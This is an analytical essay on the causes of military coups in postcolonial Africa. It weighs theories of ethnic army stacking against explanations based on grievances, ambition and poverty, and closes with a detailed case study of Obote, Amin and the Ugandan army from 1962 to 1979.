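Harkness would have expected Zambia to be fairly quiet too. Kaunda's own group did not dominate the officer corps he inherited, so it was unmatched in the sense defined earlier, but he never tried to restack it, so his officers had no reason to expect dismissal because of their ethnic group. Kaunda came from an immigrant family, and a law requiring presidential candidates to have Zambian parents kept him out of the 1996 election. He probably had too few co-ethnics in the country to fill an army, so he may have had little choice about restacking. Zambia is consistent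 with both explanations and doesn't favor either.

Lindemann's other case is Uganda, where he finds that no coup succeeded under Idi Amin or Yoweri Museveni, whose governments and armies shared the same ethnic bias. He calls the comparison of the two countries only a "plausibility probe". He counts only successful coups, in which the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so Amin's rule counts as support for the theory even though he survived at least seven attempts.

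### How long stackers stayed in power

Rulers who stacked their armies lasted longer on average than those who did not, as we would expect if an ethnic bias shared by army and government protects rulers. *The Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset* (Harkness 2022) covers all African countries from independence to 2018 and nearly 96 per cent of their leaders. According to the University of St Andrews' announcement of the results, *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021), leaders who created co-ethnic paramilitary units under their personal control ruled for an average of 147.7 months, a little over twelve years. Those who stacked only the regular military averaged 111.2 months, and those who did neither averaged 71.5.

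These averages do not prove that stacking protected anyone, because a ruler needs time to stack an army. One who lasts fifteen years can appoint co-ethnics through many rounds of promotions. A ruler whose officers overthrow him in his second year, just as he starts to replace them, may never count as a stacker. If so, the coups that restacking provoked would lower the average for rulers who appear not to have stacked. ADF Magazine, a periodical on African defence, presents Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire (formerly the Congo) as a case of successful stacking, since men from his home region made up almost 80 per cent of the officer corps by the end of his rule, but he had had three decades to appoint them.

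A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the bias could be. Suppose that stacking gives no protection at all. Every ruler faces the same constant risk of losing office, and the average ruler lasts 72 months, which is close to Harkness's figure for those who did not stack. Half of the rulers start stacking their armies on taking office, and this takes three years. About 39 per cent of these fall before they finish. The rest have already ruled for 36 months and, because their risk has not changed, last another 72 on average, for a total of 108. All the other rulers, including those who fell before finishing, average about 56 months. Rulers with stacked armies therefore last nearly twice as long as the others, even though stacking gave them no protection.

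The size of the bias in the real data depends on when a ruler is first counted as a stacker. It may be small if a few appointments are enough, but it could account for much of the gap if his co-ethnics must already dominate the high command.

Stackers also differed from other rulers in ways that affect how long a leader stays in power. The St Andrews announcement notes that leaders of well-established electoral democracies almost never stacked. The rulers who didn't stack therefore include presidents who lost an election or reached the end of their term, and their shorter rule doesn't show that their soldiers were dangerous. Bienen, Londregan and van de Walle (1994), in *Ethnicity, Leadership Succession and Economic Development in Africa*, found that economic growth lowered a leader's risk of losing power, and that among leaders from large ethnic groups, those from the largest were at greater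 risk. *Executive Turnovers in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2019), which compared 47 countries between 1960 and 2008, found that the ethnic make-up of the whole country also matters. A fair test would have to compare stackers with similar rulers in similar countries who had already survived for as long.

The figures on how deeply rulers stacked are harder to dismiss. Leaders who stacked only the highest ranks ruled for 132.1 months on average, against 111.1 for those who stacked the whole officer corps and 97.0 for those who also stacked the rank and file. Stacking a whole army should take longest, so the bias just described would give those rulers the longest tenures, but they had the shortest. One possible explanation, from Harkness's own theory, is that a ruler who replaces a dozen generals threatens few careers, and captains and majors from other groups can still hope for promotion. She has also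 noted that rulers who reserve the top commands for co-ethnics often take great care to include other groups lower down. But the cause may run the other way, because a ruler who already has many enemies in his army has more reason to stack all of it, and he might have fallen sooner whatever he did.

Rulers who relied on a circle smaller than their ethnic group, such as a clan or other subgroup, lasted longest, averaging 186.1 months, or more than fifteen years. That figure is open to the same doubts, but it suggests that rulers do not always trust their whole ethnic group, and that an army Lindemann would call biased may have its own insiders and outsiders.

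### Fewer coups, more civil wars

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, studies rulers who share control of the state's armed men with the allies who helped them to power. These partners face the same commitment problem as a ruler and his officers, so when the ruler sees a threat growing, he expels his allies. This may protect him from a coup, but he accepts a greater risk of civil war.

Roessler tested this with the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which records ethnic groups' access to government, and his own data on who took part in African coups and rebellions. He concludes that ethnic exclusion "substitutes civil war risk for coup risk". Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies they had seized power with than other groups in the government. In the first three years after such a purge, the former allies and their co-ethnics were sixteen times more likely to rebel than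 when they had been at the top of the government. This multiple is probably so large partly because groups at the centre of power rarely have reason to start an insurgency.

As Harkness explains it, Roessler's other reason for these wars, besides anger, is that a weak state governs distant regions through local leaders and their networks. When the ruler expels an ethnic group's leaders, he loses his informants in its home region and the people who could have helped him keep the peace there.

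The measures that prevent coups can also leave the army too weak to fight rebels. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, describes how Mobutu kept his best-trained units out of the wars in Zaire and sent the neglected regular army instead. Powell tested the pattern with yearly data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000, measuring coup-proofing by the number of separate ground forces able to deter a coup. For an otherwise typical country, the chance of a new civil conflict in a given year was 1.1 per cent with one such force, 3.2 per cent with three and 5.9 per cent with four. This supports the idea of a trade-off only indirectly, because a ruler can build several forces without excluding any ethnic group.

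Roessler's test is also indirect. Powell points out that it measures exclusion from political power, since reliable figures on purges of African armies hardly exist. Even Obote complained that he didn't know the size and composition of Uganda's army under Amin's command. Powell suspects that purging soldiers raises the risk of civil war even more than purging ministers does, because dismissed soldiers know how to fight.

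Harkness replies that exclusion may raise both risks at once, because a group losing its position will use whatever means it has. She also objects that Roessler explains why rulers exclude their rivals much better than he explains when those rivals strike first. One of Powell's results fits her argument, although he did not set out to test it. In his model, the odds of a new civil conflict were five to six times higher in a year with a coup attempt. Part of that increase comes from the definition of civil conflict, which could include a coup that killed at least 25 people.

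The disagreement is largely about timing. Roessler's figure of sixteen describes the three years after a group loses its place in government, while Harkness focuses mostly on the period before. Both could be right, in which case a ruler who drives out his rivals would face a higher risk of a coup at first and of war later.

### A safe end and a dangerous middle

Lindemann's matrix can also be used to track coup risk as a ruler restacks his army, though Lindemann does not use it that way. If one group holds the government and the army is balanced, the risk is medium. As the ruler promotes his co-ethnics, they become one strong faction in the officer corps, and the officers they are displacing may combine into another. The army is then polarised under a biased government, and the risk is high. It becomes low only when the ruler's group controls the key commands. If the officers instead come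 from a single rival group at the start, the risk is high until he has nearly finished restacking.

Harkness would predict much the same course. ADF Magazine quotes her as saying that building an ethnic army probably destabilises governments "at least in the short term". Both explanations therefore imply that an army rebuilt along ethnic lines can be stable once the process is complete, but that the rebuilding is dangerous. They also agree about Ahidjo, who gave his army and government the same ethnic bias without having to push many officers aside.

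Lindemann and Harkness disagree about a ruler who inherits officers from a rival group and keeps them in their posts. Lindemann considers him at high risk of a coup, because officers whose group has no place in government have a reason to seize power. Harkness expects him to be fairly safe as long as the officers believe that he will not replace them. He could also lower the risk without dismissing any officers by giving their group a real share of the cabinet, although some of his own supporters would have to give up ministries.

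A match between army and government also lasts only as long as the ruler holds office. According to ADF Magazine, Harkness found that the risk of a coup is almost 90 per cent when an election brings in a leader from a different ethnic group than the one that dominates the army, and less than 20 per cent otherwise. Both explanations predict this difference, because the new president's government no longer matches the army and the officers have good reason to expect that he will try to replace them.

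## The argument that army grievances, ambition and poverty matter more

Some writers consider ethnicity a secondary cause of coups, whereas the explanations based on fear of removal and ethnic mismatch make it the main one. In these writers' view, soldiers mostly seize power for reasons that would exist even in an army drawn from a single ethnic group. A ruler's ethnic appointments may be one grievance among many, or an excuse plotters offer afterwards.

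Wells, in *The Coup d'Etat in Theory and Practice*, sorted older theories of coups into three kinds and tested them on 35 sub-Saharan countries. Some theories explain coups by a country's economy and society, some by the army as an organisation, and some by the psychology of the men who carry them out. These causes can combine, since a poor state may well pay its soldiers badly and an ambitious major may then exploit their anger, but scholars often treated the theories as rivals.

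### Pay and British officers in East Africa

The mutinies of January 1964 are probably the clearest case of soldiers rising over their working conditions. Tanganyika had only three African commissioned officers at independence in 1961, with fifteen more in training. A few weeks before the mutiny, the British commander answered a request for faster training with a plan to Africanise the army in ten years. Then the president's office announced in a circular that "Africanization is dead" and that the government would treat all citizens alike, including Europeans and Asians who had taken Tanganyikan nationality. According to First, this had a sharp effect on men hoping for promotion. Anonymous letters of complaint had been coming from the army for weeks, but the British command saw no cause for alarm.

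On 20 January the First Battalion of the Tanganyika Rifles sounded the alarm at Colito barracks, near the capital, and arrested its officers. The Second Battalion mutinied later that day at Tabora, several hundred miles to the west. The men, led by a sergeant, demanded more pay, quicker promotion and the removal of all their British officers. The government negotiated as it would have in a strike, and by the third day the dispute seemed settled.

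Over the next two days soldiers also mutinied at Jinja in Uganda and Lanet in Kenya, where British troops put down the mutinies. In Tanganyika the mutineers raised their demands, and evidence emerged that they had been in touch with a former opposition leader and several trade unionists. The government called in British troops there too. Like Zirker, First thinks Tanganyika's mutiny came closest to a coup, and she sees the other two as only pay strikes.

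Fear of ethnic replacement can't explain any of this. The soldiers were angry because their governments were replacing British officers too slowly. Those officers, who did stand to lose their posts, did not try to keep them by force. They could return to careers in Britain, so they had far less to lose than an African officer with no other source of income.

Harkness could reply that these were mutinies and her theory is about coups, but a mutiny can grow into a coup. According to First, pay disputes led to coups in the Congo in 1960 and in Togo in 1963, where veterans of the French army wanted jobs. She argues that preventing this may take foreign troops on the government's side. In the Congo, outsiders helped the plotter instead. Four days before Mobutu moved against the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, the United Nations gave Mobutu five million francs to pay his soldiers.

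### Ghana in 1966

Ghana is a harder case for the ethnic explanations. Harkness pairs it with Senegal in a chapter on the creation of inclusive armies, but Ghana's officers did overthrow the government. The army and police removed Kwame Nkrumah, who had led the country since before independence, on 24 February 1966 while he was in Peking.

According to Africa Report (1966), an American magazine, the three chief army plotters in the coup against Nkrumah were an Ewe, an Ashanti and a Fanti. Two Ewe police commanders joined them, and the group chose a Ga, General Ankrah, to head the new government. The eight-member ruling council had three Ewe, two Ga, a Fanti, an Ashanti and a northerner. Most officers were southerners because the south had better schools. In late 1956, 26 of the army's 28 African officers came from the coastal area, as Nkrumah did.

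The officers discussed the presidential guard at length. Nkrumah's British chief of defence staff, General Alexander, had set it up as a rest posting for soldiers back from the Congo and for older men no longer fit for field duty. In 1963, some months after a bomb attack on his life, Nkrumah turned it into the President's Own Guard Regiment. This was counterbalancing, which means building a second armed force to check the regular army. Probably in July 1965, he took the regiment out of the army's command and made it answer directly to him. By 1966 it had 50 officers and 1,142 men, some Soviet weapons and Soviet advisers, and Nkrumah planned to expand it to two battalions. It was the only unit that fought for him during the coup. Afterwards, Ankrah complained that Nkrumah had created a "private army" as a counterweight to the armed forces.

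The officers' complaints about money are less convincing. They said that Nkrumah had underfunded the army, but Africa Report's figures show defence spending rising from £3.4 million in 1957–58 to an estimated £16.7 million in 1965, or from 5.3 to 8.4 per cent of the budget. The army had also grown from three battalions to nine, and inflation had reduced the value of pay, so individual soldiers may still have felt poorer. Robert Dowse, who wrote on military and police rule in Ghana, notes that neither force was badly paid or equipped by African standards and doubts that money was the main motive. He thinks the plotters feared that Nkrumah would come to favour the guard over regular units, and resented his interference in promotions and retirements.

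Nkrumah's interference in the army went on for years. In 1961 he ordered it to pick 400 cadets for training in the Soviet Union, far more than it had qualified candidates for. It eventually sent 70 young men whom Ghana's military academy had rejected. In 1964 the government told soldiers to join the ruling party. In mid-1965 Nkrumah dismissed the chief of defence staff, General Otu, and his deputy, Ankrah. The police had their own reasons for joining the plot. After a policeman tried to kill Nkrumah in January 1964, the government imprisoned eight senior police officers, disarmed the force and later took away its security intelligence work. Colonel Kotoka, who led the coup, also said that Nkrumah had wanted to send the army to fight the white minority government in Rhodesia.

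These accounts come from men who had just seized power and needed to justify it. Ankrah also accused Nkrumah of misrule and of ruining the economy. Ruth First remarks that coup leaders' phrases are so similar that they might have learned them from an army manual. *The first Ghana coup, 1966* quotes her view that the army struck largely to protect itself from Nkrumah's presidential guard, but argues that the new rulers' early plans to restore civilian government suggest a concern for the national interest. Those plans are weak evidence against her view, because officers who only wanted to get rid of the guard could also have returned to barracks once they had disbanded it.

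Ethnicity may have played some part, since three of the five main plotters against Nkrumah were Ewe. Baynham (1986), in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa*, describes lasting tension between Ashanti and Ewe in relations between Ghana's soldiers and politicians. But little suggests that Nkrumah was trying to replace Ewe officers with members of his own ethnic group, and the plotters included men from groups that were often rivals.

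Ghana therefore counts against the claim that ethnic replacement is what provokes officers, but it fits the rest of Harkness's mechanism quite well. The regular officers saw a rival force growing and acted while it was still too small to stop them. An officer who expects a presidential guard to make him powerless has the same reason to act early, whatever the guard's ethnic makeup.

### Ambition and fear of arrest

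Samuel Decalo argued in *Coups and Army Rule in Africa* (1976) that scholars had paid too much attention to social conditions and too little to officers' personal ambitions and quarrels. He described African armies as loose collections of factions, each following a particular officer and each with its own professional, ethnic and personal complaints. In such an army, an ethnic grievance could be genuine and still be mainly a way for one officer to gather followers.

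Baynham explains that rapid Africanisation often frustrated younger officers' ambitions because it gave the first African officers promotions that the next generation could not hope to match. A few years' seniority meant a wide gap in rank, and the younger men, who were often better educated than their commanders, faced a long wait for the top posts. In Ghana some officers rose two ranks at once when Nkrumah Africanised the corps in September 1961. The corps then had just over 200 Ghanaian officers. By 1966 the three services had between 550 and 650, so most had joined after the best promotions were gone.

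A coup let officers skip this queue. Kotoka rose from colonel to major-general after Nkrumah's fall, and Major Afrifa, the chief planner, became a colonel. The promotions alone don't prove that they acted to gain rank, because leaders of successful coups usually promote themselves whatever their motives.

Afrifa also had a more urgent reason to act, since he was due to face a court martial for insubordination on 25 February 1966, the day after the coup. Like the officers in Harkness's theory, he risked losing his post, but for his alleged conduct rather than his ethnic group. The trial may have affected the coup's date, but it can hardly have caused the plot, because Africa Report found that preparations had been under way for some time.

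In the Central African Republic in January 1966, Colonel Jean-Bedel Bokassa overthrew President David Dacko, a close relative. Their shared ethnicity did not protect Dacko. Bokassa said he had acted to stop another coup and a Chinese plot, reasons that First calls extravagant.

Dahomey shows how rivalries between officers can keep producing coups. In December 1967 Major Kouandété led the overthrow of General Soglo, and the plotters made Colonel Alley head of state. The next president, Emile Zinsou, retired Alley and gave his post to Kouandété. Alley was later charged with trying to abduct Kouandété, and in December 1969 officers deposed Zinsou too, apparently with Kouandété behind them. Baynham uses Dahomey as an example of coups by ambitious men who want office and the money that comes with it, though he adds that such coups often draw on ethnic or regional rivalries, which Dahomey also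 had in plenty.

Ambition is a poor explanation for why some countries have coups and others do not, because every army has ambitious officers and many armies never attempt one. In the model of an officer's choice given earlier, an officer who puts the chance of success above 50 per cent gains from a coup even if nobody threatens him. An explanation based on ambition therefore also has to cover why officers thought they could succeed, including what makes governments so easy to overthrow.

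### Poor states and repeated coups

Poverty is the best-supported explanation. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, analysed 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that poorer ones were significantly more likely to lose their governments to a coup. Because coups might also cause poverty, their analysis allowed for effects in both directions. Low income still raised the risk of a coup, while coups seemed to have little effect on income growth. The Globalist, an online magazine, reports from what is apparently the same study that each doubling of income per person cut the chance of a successful coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. Doubling income per person would therefore reduce a 10 per cent annual risk to between 3 and 6 per cent.

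Poverty can lead to a coup when a government cannot afford its civil servants. Dahomey's civil service grew from 12,000 people in 1960 to 18,000 in 1965, more than the government could pay. It cut salaries, the unions went on strike, and the army took over at the end of 1965. Soglo's military government then faced strikes over austerity too. According to Baynham, Kouandété disliked using soldiers against strikers and decided to use his units to depose Soglo instead. In Upper Volta, the army seized power in January 1966 after a dispute over civil service pay.

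However, the worldwide figures may be less informative about Africa than they seem, because comparing 121 countries partly means comparing rich states with poor ones, and nearly all the newly independent African states were poor. Income also changes slowly, so Harkness's objection about timing applies to it too, although a sudden budget crisis can explain why a coup happens in a particular year.

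Londregan and Poole also found that one coup makes further coups more likely, even after allowing for low income. Brosio (2025), in *The Coup Trap*, describes this as a pattern found across countries. But a run of coups does not by itself show that the first caused the others. Suppose that half of all countries have a 20 per cent risk of a coup every year, half have a 2 per cent risk, and a coup does not change a country's risk. Most countries that had a coup last year will belong to the high-risk half, so their average risk this year is about 18 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for countries that did not have one. That gap comes entirely from differences in risk that existed before last year's coups.

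Controlling for income removes one such difference between countries, but others may remain, such as hostile ethnic factions in the army or a ruler's habit of purging after every plot. The coup trap is therefore consistent with Harkness's theory.

### Why the results on ethnic diversity conflict

The statistical studies agree much less about ethnicity. Jackman studied the new states of black Africa from 1960 to 1975 in *The Predictability of Coups d'etat* (1978). He found more instability where one ethnic group was dominant and where more people had left farming for towns, schools and wage work. Having several political parties was also destabilising, while high turnout in the last election before independence was stabilising.

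Johnson, Slater and McGowan (1984), in *Explaining African Military Coups d'Etat, 1960-1982*, repeated Jackman's analysis and then looked only at military coups over a longer period. Jackman's model did much worse on this slightly different question. Kposowa and Jenkins (1993), in *The Structural Sources of Military Coups in Postcolonial Africa, 1957-1984*, counted plots and failed attempts as well as successful coups, and again found ethnic antagonism among the main causes. They traced this antagonism to cultural diversity and political competition, whereas Jackman had pointed to a single dominant group.

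Harkness replies, much as Lindemann does, that the tests suggesting ethnicity has a small or unreliable effect measure the wrong thing. A common measure of diversity is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. For a country whose three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the population, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.62. This figure is the same whether the president's group holds every command or none, and it doesn't change if he dismisses half of his officers.

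This reply is a good explanation of how the older studies could have missed a real effect of restacking, but it does not show that there was one. Harkness's own statistical tests have to show that, while controlling for wealth and diversity.

### Kingdoms and rural allies

A ruler's decision to rebuild the army along ethnic lines and the coup that followed might also share a much older cause. In *Ethnic Violence in Africa* (2019), Jack Paine argues that ethnic groups that had their own states before colonial rule, such as the Baganda in Uganda, often entered independence with advantages that gave them access to central power. Their presence also made it harder for leaders of different groups to trust each other. Rulers risked a coup if they shared power with these groups and a rebellion if they shut other groups out. Paine finds that groups with a pre-colonial state were more often involved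 in coups, while the other groups in their countries were more likely to fight civil wars.

If he is right, some rulers may have restacked their armies in response to a coup threat that already existed. A president who faces a powerful old kingdom has good reason to distrust officers from it, and those officers might have moved against him even if he had left the army alone. But a kingdom's history doesn't change from one year to the next, so it does little to explain when a coup will come. Restacking explains that timing, even if the kingdom's history could explain which rulers felt they had to restack.

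Beth Rabinowitz, in *Coups, Rivals, and the Modern State* (2018), emphasises the choices rulers made after independence. She argues that those who allied with chiefs and other powerful people in the countryside were more secure than those who relied on the towns. Urban supporters such as civil servants and trade unionists can turn on a government quickly when money runs short, as they did in Dahomey. Nkrumah also fits the argument, since he weakened the chiefs and paid cocoa farmers well below the world price, and few people defended him in the 1966 coup.

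A ruler without rural allies might also be more tempted to fill the army with members of his own ethnic group, because he has few others to rely on. Restacking and coups would then occur together even if neither caused the other. Paine and Rabinowitz both give reasons why rulers who restacked should be compared only with others who inherited similar rivals and had similar support.

### Where the predictions differ

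If professional grievances cause coups, unpaid wages or a new guard that rivals the army should provoke officers whatever the army's ethnic make-up. The plotters should come from several groups, including the ruler's own, and he should be able to calm them by raising pay or disbanding the guard, without changing any ethnic appointments. Harkness would expect an ethnically mixed guard to alarm officers less than one drawn from the ruler's group. Lindemann would expect little danger as long as the government and the regular army were both ethnically balanced. Ghana fits the grievance argument better than it fits Harkness's or Lindemann's.

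If personal ambition or fear of arrest is the main cause, coups should depend on individual officers and the posts they hold. An officer under investigation would be dangerous even if the rest of his ethnic group were secure, and a commander from the ruler's own group would be as dangerous as any other with the same troops and hopes of success. Bokassa's coup fits this prediction, as do quarrels among the winners once they no longer have a common enemy.

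If poverty and past coups matter more than ethnic restructuring of the army, then countries with similar incomes and coup histories should have about as many coup attempts whether or not their rulers rebuilt the army along ethnic lines. Economic growth should also make rulers safer in both groups. If the rulers who rebuilt their armies still faced many more coup attempts, and those attempts clustered in the years when they were replacing officers, poverty could explain why their governments were weak but not why soldiers attempted coups when they did.

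## Uganda: Obote, Amin and the army, 1962–1979

Milton Obote, Uganda's first prime minister, belonged to the Langi, a northern people who made up about one in eighteen Ugandans. He inherited an army that Britain had recruited mostly in the north, and both he and his army commander, Idi Amin, tried to fill it with men they could trust. Amin's supporters overthrew Obote in January 1971, and Amin then rebuilt the army far more violently than Obote had. Harkness uses Uganda to show that rebuilding an army along ethnic lines is dangerous, while Lindemann uses it to show that a ruler is safe once his government and army share an ethnic bias.

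### The northern army and the self-coup of 1966

Uganda's first colonial soldiers were Nubians, Muslims of mixed Sudanese origin whom Lugard led south in the 1890s. By 1908, according to Zirker, they made up 595 of the 774 men in the Ugandan part of Britain's East African force. Outsiders could become Nubian by adopting the group's language, customs and religion. Most Nubians left the army after the First World War. Britain also recruited Acholi, Langi and men from West Nile, a north-western district where the Lugbara, Madi, Alur and Kakwa lived. Development went mainly to the south, above all to Buganda, the kingdom of the Baganda, Uganda's largest ethnic group.

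Obote governed in alliance with Buganda's royalist party until mid-1964. After it broke up, the royalists joined a faction of southern and western politicians who wanted him out, and both sides looked for support in the army. The army commander, Shaban Opolot, had family ties with the Kabaka, Buganda's king, so Obote relied on northern officers, especially Opolot's deputy, Amin. In mid-1965 Obote took direct control of the defence ministry. Lindemann writes that the Kabaka and Opolot responded by recruiting a secret force and moving units loyal to Obote to distant posts.

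In February 1966 Obote's opponents launched a parliamentary inquiry into claims that he and other northern leaders had taken gold and ivory from Congolese rebels. On 22 February he had the leading opponents arrested and took all powers of government. When Baganda leaders protested, he purged the army of Baganda soldiers, replaced them with northerners and sent troops against the Kabaka's palace.

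Lindemann's theory fits these events well. The same two factions divided the government and the army, each was gathering soldiers, and the one that feared defeat struck first. Harkness's theory fits only in part. Obote did act because he expected to lose office, but he was the ruler, and his opponents threatened him with a parliamentary inquiry, not a purge of officers. The purge that followed provoked no coup. By Lindemann's figures, Baganda held only 9.4 per cent of army command posts in 1966, and Obote had already jailed the politicians who might have supported them. The model of an officer's choice predicts that men with such poor chances will accept removal. Pay explains little, since Obote had granted soldiers generous concessions after the 1964 mutiny.

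Scholars also disagree on whether 1966 was a coup. Lindemann's 2011 article lists it as the first of four in Uganda because his definition covers the removal of a head of state, and the Kabaka was president. His *Exclusionary Elite Bargains and Civil War Onset* (2010) describes Amin's takeover as the country's first successful military coup. Obote's action was a self-coup, so starting the count with Amin's takeover is more useful for judging what officers did.

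### Obote and Amin recruit separate followings

After 1966, Obote built up the General Service Unit, a paramilitary force recruited from his home district, and filled another unit, the Special Forces, with Langi. Amin, who had replaced Opolot as army commander, recruited mainly in West Nile. Each man therefore had reason to fear the following the other was building.

In Lindemann's figures by ethnic group, the government columns cover the "inner core" and are averaged over several years, while the army columns cover a single year. The smaller northern groups probably include the Kakwa, Amin's people.

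| Group | Population, 1959 (%) | Army command, 1966 (%) | Military police command, 1969 (%) | Obote's inner core, 1962–70 (%) | Amin's inner core, 1971–79 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langi | 5.6 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Acholi | 4.4 | 15.2 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lugbara | 3.7 | 8.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Madi | 1.2 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Alur | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Smaller northern groups | 1.4 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
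| Baganda | 16.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 21.2 |
| Other Ugandans | 63.6 | 42.2 | 28.0 | 52.1 | 27.7 |
| Non-Ugandans | 1.9 | – | – | 2.9 | 6.9 |

The Langi and Acholi together held 29 per cent of army command posts in 1966, nearly three times their share of the population but far from a majority. In the military police, officers from West Nile peoples held more command posts than they did. The percentages fit a command of 36 officers, of whom 15 were Lugbara, Madi or Alur and eight were Acholi or Langi. Lindemann writes that the Langi, Acholi and Iteso, an eastern people, held the key posts in the officer corps, but his army figures give the Iteso only 5.8 per cent and their neighbours the Basoga 14.0. He may have swapped the two.

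He classifies Obote's government after 1966 as balanced and the army as polarised between an Acholi–Langi faction and a West Nile one. "Balanced" is generous, because the Langi had three times their proportional share of the inner core while the Acholi and Lugbara had no place in it. Even with this classification, his theory predicts only a medium risk of a coup. He explains that Obote's broad government did little to protect Obote because it had lost much of its legitimacy by attacking Buganda. That explanation is reasonable, but he could only have added it once he knew the outcome.

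Obote survived an assassination attempt in December 1969 and another in 1970. Harkness writes that Obote, who was also growing suspicious of Amin's recruiting, then decided to restrict the officer corps to the Langi and their Acholi allies. Zirker describes senior Nubian officers growing wary as they were moved to posts where they could do less harm. In late 1970 Obote demoted Amin and his closest associates.

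These demotions support Harkness's argument, but they don't prove that Obote meant to remove everyone from West Nile. In September 1970 he made Suleiman Hussein, an Alur from that district, army chief of staff. Obote may have been trying to split the West Nile officers, or he may only have wanted to be rid of Amin. The cause is also harder to identify because some of the danger existed before Obote began to narrow the officer corps. He was responding to attempts on his life and to a commander who was raising his own following.

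### The coup of January 1971

Soldiers seized power on 25 January 1971, while Obote was at a Commonwealth meeting in Singapore. Amin said afterwards that Obote had met secretly with senior police and army officers, and that they had decided to use Acholi and Langi troops to disarm and purge everyone else in the army. If this was true, Uganda would fit Harkness's theory almost perfectly.

The evidence for the meeting is poor. Harkness presents it as Amin's claim and cites a 1971 issue of Keesing's, a digest of news reports. She cites the same issue for the statement that the Acholi and Langi already made up roughly 75 per cent of the army. A digest of that date would have repeated what the new government was telling reporters, so the figure may also come from Amin's side and does not independently confirm the meeting.

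Lindemann's 29 per cent describes commanders in 1966, while the 75 per cent describes the whole army in 1971, so the first figure does not refute the second. Amin's later killings provide a rough check on the 75 per cent. The army had almost 10,000 men in 1968, and Zirker estimates that Amin killed perhaps 5,000 Acholi and Langi soldiers. If both numbers are about right and the army had not grown much, the two groups must have made up at least half of it. So 75 per cent is possible for the ranks, though the estimate of deaths is uncertain. Nothing supports a figure that high for the officers, who matter more in a coup.

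There is better evidence that Amin's own followers expected his arrest. *Beyond Idi Amin* (Lowman, 2020) uses testimony that former soldiers and officials gave to a Ugandan human rights inquiry in 1986. In their account, the coup began as a mutiny. A sergeant-major named Musa heard that Amin was about to be arrested and rallied a few men at the Malire Mechanised Regiment. They broke into the armoury, took several armoured personnel carriers and disarmed their senior officers. Overnight they captured the key institutions of government in Kampala, the capital, and nearby Entebbe. Others secured the barracks at Jinja, in the east, and the military police barracks at Makindye.

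The soldiers contacted Amin only then. Before settling on Amin, they may have discussed making Felix Onama, the acting defence minister, the public face of the new government. Lowman doubts that Amin took much active part in the main events of the coup, whereas Harkness writes that Amin struck first. The witnesses spoke fifteen years after the coup, and senior men might have preferred to say that sergeants had started it. But their account helps to explain how a handful of men with armoured vehicles could defeat an army in which, on almost any estimate, the Acholi and Langi greatly outnumbered them.

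If Lowman is right, fear of removal caused the coup, but in a different form from the one Harkness describes. The men who acted first depended on Amin and feared what would happen to them once he was gone. Most were too junior for Obote to have noticed. They acted on a rumour, which is enough to prompt a coup in the model of an officer's choice.

It is less clear that the soldiers who carried out the coup feared for their ethnic groups. Many of the key men came from West Nile, and Lowman thinks West Nilers may have been a majority of those who acted. He still warns against calling it a West Nile coup, and stresses that it came from within the Malire regiment and the military police. A patron's arrest would threaten his followers even in an army drawn from one ethnic group. In Uganda, however, fear of losing a patron is hard to separate from fear for an ethnic group, because Amin had recruited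 so many of his followers from his home region.

Soon after the coup, the political scientist Michael Lofchie argued instead that the army had acted like a social class, protecting privileges that Obote's socialist programme threatened. Lindemann objects that Obote had hardly put the programme into effect and that soldiers remained well supplied until the coup. Pay was therefore probably not the main cause, but Obote may have threatened soldiers' careers. His son, Jimmy Akena, who is hardly a neutral witness, told Lindemann that Obote had planned to build a new army from members of his party, as Julius Nyerere did in Tanzania. Such a plan would have alarmed Amin's men whatever the recruits' ethnicity.

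Foreign help might explain why the plotters won, but it doesn't explain why soldiers at Malire feared Amin's arrest. Some writers have blamed foreign governments for the coup. Britain disliked Obote's plan to take majority stakes in foreign companies and his campaign against British arms sales to South Africa. Israel had been sending help through Uganda to rebels in southern Sudan until Obote stopped it. The British files now available contain little evidence that Britain organised the coup. Israel is a more likely accomplice, but it could only have exploited an existing quarrel.

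Historians have also disagreed about how long Amin had been planning the coup. The journalist David Martin saw it as the end of a years-long rise to power. Michael Twaddle thought the crisis had developed in "a matter of days rather than years", and Lowman's evidence favours Twaddle's view. Harkness would expect a sudden crisis if Amin's demotion, and then talk of his arrest, convinced his followers that they were running out of time. The best-supported conclusion is that Obote meant to remove Amin and that Amin's circle knew or believed it. Amin's claim that Obote was about to disarm every soldier who was not Acholi or Langi remains unproven.

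### Amin's massacres and his new army

Amin's men began arresting and killing Acholi and Langi soldiers in February 1971, and hundreds fled. In April the army caught several hundred deserters at the Sudanese border and massacred them at Ogwec Corner. Two months later soldiers of the Simba Battalion at Mbarara killed hundreds of their Acholi and Langi comrades, and similar massacres followed at Moroto, Jinja and Magamaga. The last massacre of this first wave came around the end of the year, when guards took some 600 men, most of whom had been in prison since the coup, to Mutukula and killed them.

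Lowman does not think the massacres were inevitable. The new rulers had only a loose hold on the army, and Obote was gathering the deserters abroad. Escapes gave the regime more reason to distrust the soldiers who remained, and further killings then led more of them to flee. This kind of commitment problem could turn a limited purge into the destruction of two ethnic groups within the army, but the men who gave the orders are no less responsible for it.

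Amin replaced the dead and the exiled with Kakwa, Nubians and southern Sudanese, including former rebels from Sudan. Zirker also mentions a presidential guard of 400 Palestinians. According to Lindemann, Kakwa, Nubians and Sudanese held 60 per cent of the top 22 army posts by 1977, and 80 per cent of the men in those posts were Muslim, compared with about one in twenty Ugandans. West Nilers, Nubians and Sudanese made up 75 per cent of the government's inner core in 1977 and 78 per cent in 1979.

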